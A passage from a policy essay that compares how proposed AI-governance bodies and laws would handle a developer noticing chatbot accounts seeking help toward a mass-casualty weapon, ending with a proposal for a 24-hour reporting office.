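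The fusion centre would change the most. An employee with a security clearance could take the pattern of requests to analysts that afternoon, with legal protection, and ask whether it matched anything they knew. The analysts might not be able to share the details, but they could advise the company to keep the accounts open or close them. Other developers could search for the same pattern. Under Hersman's rules, the centre wouldn't receive the users' names, so the company would still have to give those to an intelligence agency or the FBI separately.

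The FRONTIER Act as introduced wouldn't require a report either. The developer could probably use the bill's confidential channel for catastrophic risks. A verifier might decide that the model posed an imminent danger and refer it to the commerce secretary, but the secretary's power is to restrict the model, and the problem is three accounts. The defence bill would bring in the Pentagon within a week if the developer was a large contractor and the users had found a serious weakness in its safeguards. An embedded evaluator would matter most if the company's managers decided to close the accounts and say nothing, as OpenAI's did before Tumbler Ridge. The evaluator could object, and perhaps call the government if the contract allowed it.

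Hospitals and utilities would have nothing to report until somebody fell ill. The network of institutes could ask whether developers elsewhere had seen similar requests, if export rules let the Americans describe them. If the institute running the project was Chinese, using the US–China channel would warn the people involved. If it belonged to a third country, the Chinese government might help. An international AI agency probably wouldn't notice three chatbot accounts. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors of its own.

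The cheapest improvement would be to name one office with security-cleared staff and require developers to tell it within 24 hours about any credible attempt to build a weapon that could kill many people. The office could be small because few cases would qualify and it wouldn't need to test models. It still wouldn't hear about attempts that used a downloaded open-weight model, because the developer couldn't see them.
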